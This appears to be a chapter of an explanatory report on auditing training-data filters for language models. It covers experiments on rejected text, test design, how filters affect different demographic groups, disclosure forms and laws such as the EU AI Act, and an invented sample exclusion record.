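Inspecting removed text can lead to a better filter, as it did for FineWeb2. Many of its collections for small languages contained mostly text in a larger, related language. Penedo and colleagues listed words that were common in each small language and rare in others, and for about a third of the languages they dropped documents that contained none of the listed words. When they inspected the removed text, they noticed that the lists were too strict for some languages, such as pidgins based on English, so they restored documents whose web address contained the language's name, its code or a similar clue.

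A manual audit of three of the languages found that the step raised the share of documents in the right language by almost 30% in some cases. That figure covers only the documents the filter kept. Reviewers would have to read the rejected documents to find out how much genuine text in those languages the filter deleted. It could have deleted a lot, even where the kept data improved greatly.

Reviewers can also be wrong, as the South Pole ground station's readings were. An expert may reject an unusual case because it contradicts the textbook, and a reviewer from one region may not recognise another region's usage. When reviewers disagree, it may be better to keep the record and write down the reason than to let a majority decide.

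### Train on the rejects

Reviewers can judge the rejected records, but only training can show whether a model does worse without them. The standard design is to train one model with the filter and one without, then compare them. Developers can also train a model only on the rejected records to see how much useful material the filter removed.

In 2026, Gold and colleagues trained six versions of ELMOD, their small German and English model, each with 2.7 billion parameters and on 20 billion tokens. They trained one version on documents that hand-written rules had rejected, for example for being too short or having too few common German words. In one web snapshot, those rules had removed 77% of the documents that reached them. They trained the other versions on text that had passed the rules, with different minimum scores for educational value, or on pages that a language model had rewritten.

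The model trained on rejected text had the lowest average score on German versions of three standard tests, though it still improved during training. Training on text that had passed the rules gave clearly better results. Also requiring an educational score of at least 1 out of 5 made no further difference. Raising the minimum to 2 helped, but a minimum of 3 was no better than 2.

The result suggests that the rejected text was worse on average, which supports the rules. But in FineWeb's 2013 snapshot, a model trained on the text that deduplication had deleted did better than one trained on the text it had kept. Neither experiment could show whether the rejects included valuable rare records, because a few thousand good medical pages would hardly affect a model trained on billions of tokens of mostly poor text.

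A more targeted experiment would put back only the rejected records from the slice in question. One model would train on the kept data plus those records, and another on the kept data plus the same amount of ordinary text. If the first did better on questions about the slice, the improvement would probably come from the restored records rather than the extra text.

Experiments of this kind take a lot of computing. For the first FineWeb dataset, Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models, using about 80,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or more than 1,100 hours per model on average. They trained two models for each version of the data, with different random samples and starting values, to reduce the effect of chance. The FineWeb2 team trained 207 models just to choose thresholds for its quality rules. A smaller team might reserve paired training for the one or two slices where the earlier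 steps found large losses and a mistake would be serious.

### Choose tests that can show a loss

The test data must be taken from before the filter is applied. Otherwise the filter removes the same unusual records from the test data as from the training data, and the model appears to lose nothing. In Mannheim, the prediction error fell misleadingly because anonymisation had also changed the outcomes the model had to predict.

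Mansour and Heckel's results show how much the choice of test data matters. They trained small models on seven filtered web datasets and measured perplexity on unseen text from each. The table shows the results for three of the models (lower is better).

| Test text | Trained on C4 | Trained on DCLM-Baseline | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 43.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 54.8 | 32.3 | 57.2 |
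| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| Paloma, a mixed collection that includes Twitter, Reddit, code and academic text | 55.9 | 42.2 | 66.3 |

Each model outperformed the others on text from the dataset it was trained on. A developer who tested only on FineWeb-Edu text would choose the FineWeb-Edu model, which had the worst result of the seven on Paloma. Formatting differences may explain some of the gaps, particularly on DCLM-Baseline.

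A team can draw records of the relevant kind at random from the raw data and have reviewers discard spam and other junk by hand. It should set the remaining records aside before training and delete any near-copies from the training data.

Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute for an audit, partly because of how developers choose them. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues wanted tests on which small models scored above chance, improved steadily during training and gave similar results from run to run. For FineWeb2, 84 of the 197 tests they tried met similar criteria. These criteria make sense for comparing datasets with small models, but a test on rare diseases would probably fail them because such models know too little about the subject. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that the tests they chose for FineWeb2 don't measure bias or diversity.

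A test for one slice also needs enough questions. If one model answers 50% correctly and the other 45%, the team needs about 1,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, treating the two sets of answers as independent. Fewer may be enough if both models answer the same questions and the team compares them question by question. More questions don't reduce the variation between training runs, so the team should also train more than one model of each kind.

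Model size is harder to deal with. A model with one or two billion parameters may fail nearly every question about a rare disease whether or not its training data included the relevant pages. The pair then shows no difference, even if a much larger model would have learned from those pages. As a partial remedy, Gold and colleagues compared the probabilities their models gave to the full text of each answer in multiple-choice tests, which is more reliable for small models than asking them to choose a letter. Measuring how well a model predicts text from the slice can also reveal a difference before the model can answer questions, though it is little help in detecting a single wrong dose.

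The team can also repeat the comparison at two or three model sizes. If the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widens with size, the full-size model will probably lose more than the small ones did. If both models score near chance even at the largest size the team can test, the experiment is inconclusive, and the team has to decide about the filter using the retention rates and the reviewers' judgment.

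## How to document what was excluded

An audit helps later users only if the developer publishes the results, and few developers do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to find out how developers removed harmful text and how much they disclosed about it.

### What developers disclose now

Many reports describe their safety filtering only in general terms. Google's Gemini report, for example, says that the team performed safety filtering based on its own policies. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, don't mention safety filtering. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, were made by further training other teams' models, so their makers had no pretraining data to filter. Most developers didn't release the scripts that an outsider would need to repeat the filtering. The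 survey names only one team, the makers of Dolma, that checked how its toxicity classifier treated different English dialects.

Vague descriptions are a problem because filters of the same type can remove very different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 web documents each. Profanity-check, the classifier that the makers of the Pile used, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged. The two word lists also differed. The Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual words, while the five most frequent matches on the Hatebase list included "slave" and "married to". If a developer reports only that they used "a list of slurs", a reader is unlikely to realize that the list might remove sentences about marriage.

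To measure the effect on different groups, the researchers used Wikidata to look up the people named in each sample. They sorted the mentions by gender and by whether the person was of Western or "post-colonial" origin. The post-colonial category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
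|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference set | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference set | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

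Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters further reduce the representation of vulnerable groups, especially women. The direction is fairly clear for women, but the effect is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% (calculated from these rates) after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The quality classifier based on Reddit-linked pages removed far more text and raised women's share to 24.7%. Most of the imbalance therefore existed before any of these filters ran. The results for origin are mixed, since the Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western people more often.

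Pornography also explains some of the gap between men and women, because "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. The test covers only people notable enough to have a Wikidata entry.

The two quality classifiers could not replace a harm filter. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those flagged by the harm filters. A developer who describes a quality filter as a safety measure may therefore mislead users about what remains in the data as well as what is missing.

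*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 41, partly because the researchers had replaced 55 of the indicators and made some others stricter. Companies averaged 31% on disclosing how they acquired their training data and 15% on disclosing five of its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 disclosed none of the five.

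Three indicators for data processing cover the methods a company uses, the purpose of each method and how the company carries it out. A company could earn all three points without reporting how much text a filter removed or whose text it was. For data sources, Wan and colleagues now ask only about the five largest of each type, because companies disclosed nothing when asked for more. This may get more answers, but it leaves out small sources, where many tail cases are likely to be. IBM earned every point for the data and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so a company's own choices affect how much it discloses.

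### Forms for describing a dataset

The best-known form is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018. A dataset's makers answer its list of questions in prose. If the dataset is a sample from a larger set, they should describe that set and explain whether the sample represents it. They should describe any cleaning, including the removal of records, and state whether they saved the raw data and where others can get it. They should also explain how the cleaning could affect later uses and list any tasks for which the dataset is unsuitable.

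A careful developer could describe a filter fully in those answers, but the form doesn't require the number of records removed or the retention rate for any group. "We removed low-quality pages" would be an acceptable answer to the question about cleaning. The question about information missing from individual records explicitly excludes anything the developer removed on purpose. The question about raw data is probably the most useful to later users, because anyone who can get that data can measure the losses independently.

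Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports often follow such templates but give very generic answers. Google's report on Gemma, for instance, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content".

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data in 2018. In a data statement, a dataset's makers describe the language variety, the speakers and annotators, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. They also explain which texts they selected and why, including any later narrowing of the selection. A reader might notice that the description of speakers leaves out a group, but could not tell from this alone whether a filter had removed the group or the source had never contained it.

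In their 2021 paper on C4, Dodge and colleagues recommended documenting a web dataset's metadata, the text it includes and the text it excludes. Their figures on the blocklist are a good example of how to document excluded text.

Kamdje Wabo and colleagues published the ADAQI checklist for anonymised data in September 2026. It has 29 items in seven areas. They also supply a fill-in-the-blank paragraph in which researchers name the software, the privacy model and its settings, and explain how they transformed each quasi-identifier. Researchers also give the suppression rate, state whether it was uniform across subgroups or over time, and report how much the data and the results changed.

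This is the only one of these forms that has blanks for a removal rate and how it varied between groups, but the choice of groups still matters. At k = 5, the hospital in Mannheim could truthfully have reported a suppression rate below 1% in every year of admission without revealing that many diagnosis codes had disappeared. Kamdje Wabo and colleagues therefore also want authors to report which clinical categories were lost. Their form is for studies of anonymised clinical data, but most of the blanks would also suit a toxicity filter.

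### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and makers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

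The template covers filters only in part. A developer who used part of a large public dataset, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, must indicate the general approach to selecting that part. The developer must also describe, in general terms, any measures to remove illegal content, such as blocklists or classifiers. The instructions for that field exclude data selection meant to make a model more capable, so the field doesn't cover quality classifiers.

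A reader of the summary can't work out how much a filter removed. Developers give only the size of the data after processing, within broad ranges. A developer who kept two trillion tokens of a crawl and one who kept nine trillion would tick the same box, which runs from one billion to ten trillion. For pages they crawled themselves, developers list the top 10% of sites by amount of content, and only sites whose content they used, so a site that a filter removed completely would not appear.

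The Commission left out these details to protect the "precise manner in which providers curate the data". Mondaq's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template* describes what seems to be an earlier draft, which required developers to describe any content they considered unwanted and how they removed it. That requirement would have covered many more filters.

Compliance was poor at first. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found five published summaries to assess in March 2026, and four passed. The best summary was for Apertus, an open Swiss model. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, and the AI Office could not yet impose fines.

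Regulators can see more than the public. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. This documentation must cover how they selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and how they checked it for biases. Open models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement.

Article 10 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or some medical devices. Their developers must use sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination or endanger health, and identify data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act. If a filter removed nearly all records of a rare disease that a diagnostic system is meant to detect, the developer would have to address the gap but would not have to tell the public that a filter had caused it.

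These rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. The law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products.

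California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. They must state whether they cleaned, processed or modified the datasets, and for what purpose. A sentence saying they removed duplicates and harmful text to improve the model would probably satisfy this requirement.

None of these laws, then, requires a developer to tell the public how much a filter removed or from whom.

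| Form or law | Filtering method | Amount removed | Removal by group | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Yes | No | No, but covers whether a sample is representative | Voluntary |
| Data statements | Reasons for selecting texts | No | No | Voluntary |
| ADAQI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| EU public summary | Some filters, in general terms | No | No | Mandatory |
| EU technical documentation for general-purpose models | Yes | No | No, but covers how the developer looked for biases | Mandatory, for regulators |
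| Article 10 of the AI Act | Data preparation in general | No | No, but developers must examine biases and gaps | Mandatory from December 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | No | No | Mandatory |

### Publishing scores and leaving the cut to users

Some developers avoid part of the problem by publishing documents with scores or labels, so that each user can decide what to remove. RedPajama-V2, which Together AI released in 2023, contains over 100 billion web documents in five languages. About 30 billion of them come with more than 40 measurements each, including perplexity, the number of matches with the Shutterstock list and scores from classifiers with different reference sets. Before training a model, a user can take all the pages that name a rare disease, try out a cut-off and count how many remain.

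The documents without these measurements are the ones that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted least well. Many are probably junk, but they likely include unusual material too.

Essential-Web, a 24-trillion-token dataset that Essential AI released in 2025, has labels on every document, including its subject, type, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. Another label marks pages where content seems to be missing, which could help to find pages that have lost a table. The developers used simple database queries on the labels to select text for particular fields. A model trained on their medical selection scored 8.6% higher than models trained on the best existing web datasets, but one trained on their mathematics selection scored 8.0% lower. Someone building a medical model could keep every page labelled as medical, even if an educational classifier would have rejected it.

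Labels can't show what earlier steps removed. Both datasets consist of text that an extractor had already taken from the HTML, and Essential AI had removed duplicates before adding labels. A small model assigned the labels in Essential-Web, and it may be wrong most often about rare text. If a company uses the scores to make its own cut but publishes only the finished model, the exclusion remains undocumented.

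### A sample exclusion record

The record below is for an invented quality classifier used to filter English health pages. The retention rates for slices come from samples of the pages that reached the filter, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Remove advertising, spam and broken text from health pages |
| Version | HealthFilter 2.1, March 2026. Reference set: 50,000 pages from hospitals and encyclopedias |
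| Position in pipeline | After language detection and deduplication, which have their own records |
| Threshold | Keeps pages that score 0.35 or more |
| Volume removed | 14 million of 40 million pages (35%) |
| Retention, all pages | 65% |
| Retention, hospital and health service pages | 352 of 400: 88% (84–91%) |
| Retention, pages naming a rare disease | 150 of 300: 50% (44–56%) |
| Retention, patient forum posts | 160 of 400: 40% (35–45%) |
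| Retention, drug leaflets with dosage tables | 90 of 300: 30% (25–35%) |
| Retention, pages in Nigerian Pidgin | 3 of 20: 15% (5–36%) |
| Known losses | Two pharmacists judged 164 of the 210 rejected leaflets valid. The classifier appears to treat tables as broken text |
| Effect on models | Unknown. No paired training yet |
| Reject sample | 50,000 random rejects and 50,000 that scored from 0.30 to 0.35, available to approved researchers until December 2028. Another 1,900 pages contained patients' names, and only the count remains |
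| Unfit uses | Answering questions about doses without a separate drug database; recognising symptoms in patients' own words; advising speakers of Nigerian Pidgin; estimating how common a disease is |

A developer can fill in most of these fields from an audit's logs, samples and reviews, and readers can then draw their own conclusions. For example, 30% of drug leaflets passed filtering, compared with 65% of all pages, so the leaflets' share of the dataset fell to 46% of its previous level. A hospital choosing a model to answer questions about medicines would know from these figures to test it on doses.

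The figure for Nigerian Pidgin is very uncertain because it comes from only 20 pages, but the developer should still publish it. If the row were missing, a reader might assume the filter had no effect on that slice. The entry on models is also useful, because without it readers might take a low retention rate as proof that a model became worse.

A record of what a filter excluded becomes outdated when the developer changes the threshold or retrains the classifier, so each model's documentation should name the version of the filter used on its training data. The developer should also report what share of each slice remained after the whole pipeline, for users who only want to know what reached the model.

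### Removed material that developers can't publish

Some removed material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to keep. A developer can report it to the authorities and publish the number of items, the date and the method of detection. For example, after researchers at Stanford found links to such images in the LAION-5B dataset in 2023, LAION withdrew the dataset. It released a cleaned version in 2024 and reported that it had removed 2,236 links by matching them against lists from child protection organisations. A developer can't check for false alarms by looking at suspected images, so an organisation with legal authority to view them would have to estimate the error rate.

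Privacy law also limits what a developer may store. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can often have their personal data erased, and organisations may not keep it longer than they need it. The developer can calculate the retention rates, then delete the rejected text on a fixed date and keep only the totals. Very small totals can identify people, so the developer should merge small groups or report "fewer than 10".

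Measuring retention by ethnicity or health may require sensitive data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for some processing of such data to detect bias, which should make these measurements easier.

Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold a filter's code but a weaker reason to withhold its effects, because a competitor could not rebuild a classifier just from learning that it kept 30% of drug leaflets. The developer can publish the retention rates and show the code, reference set and exact thresholds in confidence to a regulator or an independent auditor.

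Lawsuits are harder to deal with, because a log of rejected pages is also a list of pages that the developer copied. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* observes that a vague disclosure is easier to defend than a specific one. Totals by topic or dialect reduce the risk because they don't identify individual works, though a court might still order the company to hand over the full log.

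A list of removed documents can itself also be dangerous. If O'Brien and colleagues had published the documents they removed from their training data, they would have given readers a guide to the literature on biological threats. A developer can instead publish the subject of the removed documents, the number removed, and the share of documents kept on related harmless subjects, such as vaccine research and the treatment of poisoning. Approved researchers could read a sample of the removed documents under supervision.

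Even without a list, anyone with both the old and new versions of a dataset can compare them to find what is missing. LAION anticipated this, and the links missing from its cleaned version include many harmless ones, so comparing the versions lets people clean their old copies without revealing which images are illegal.
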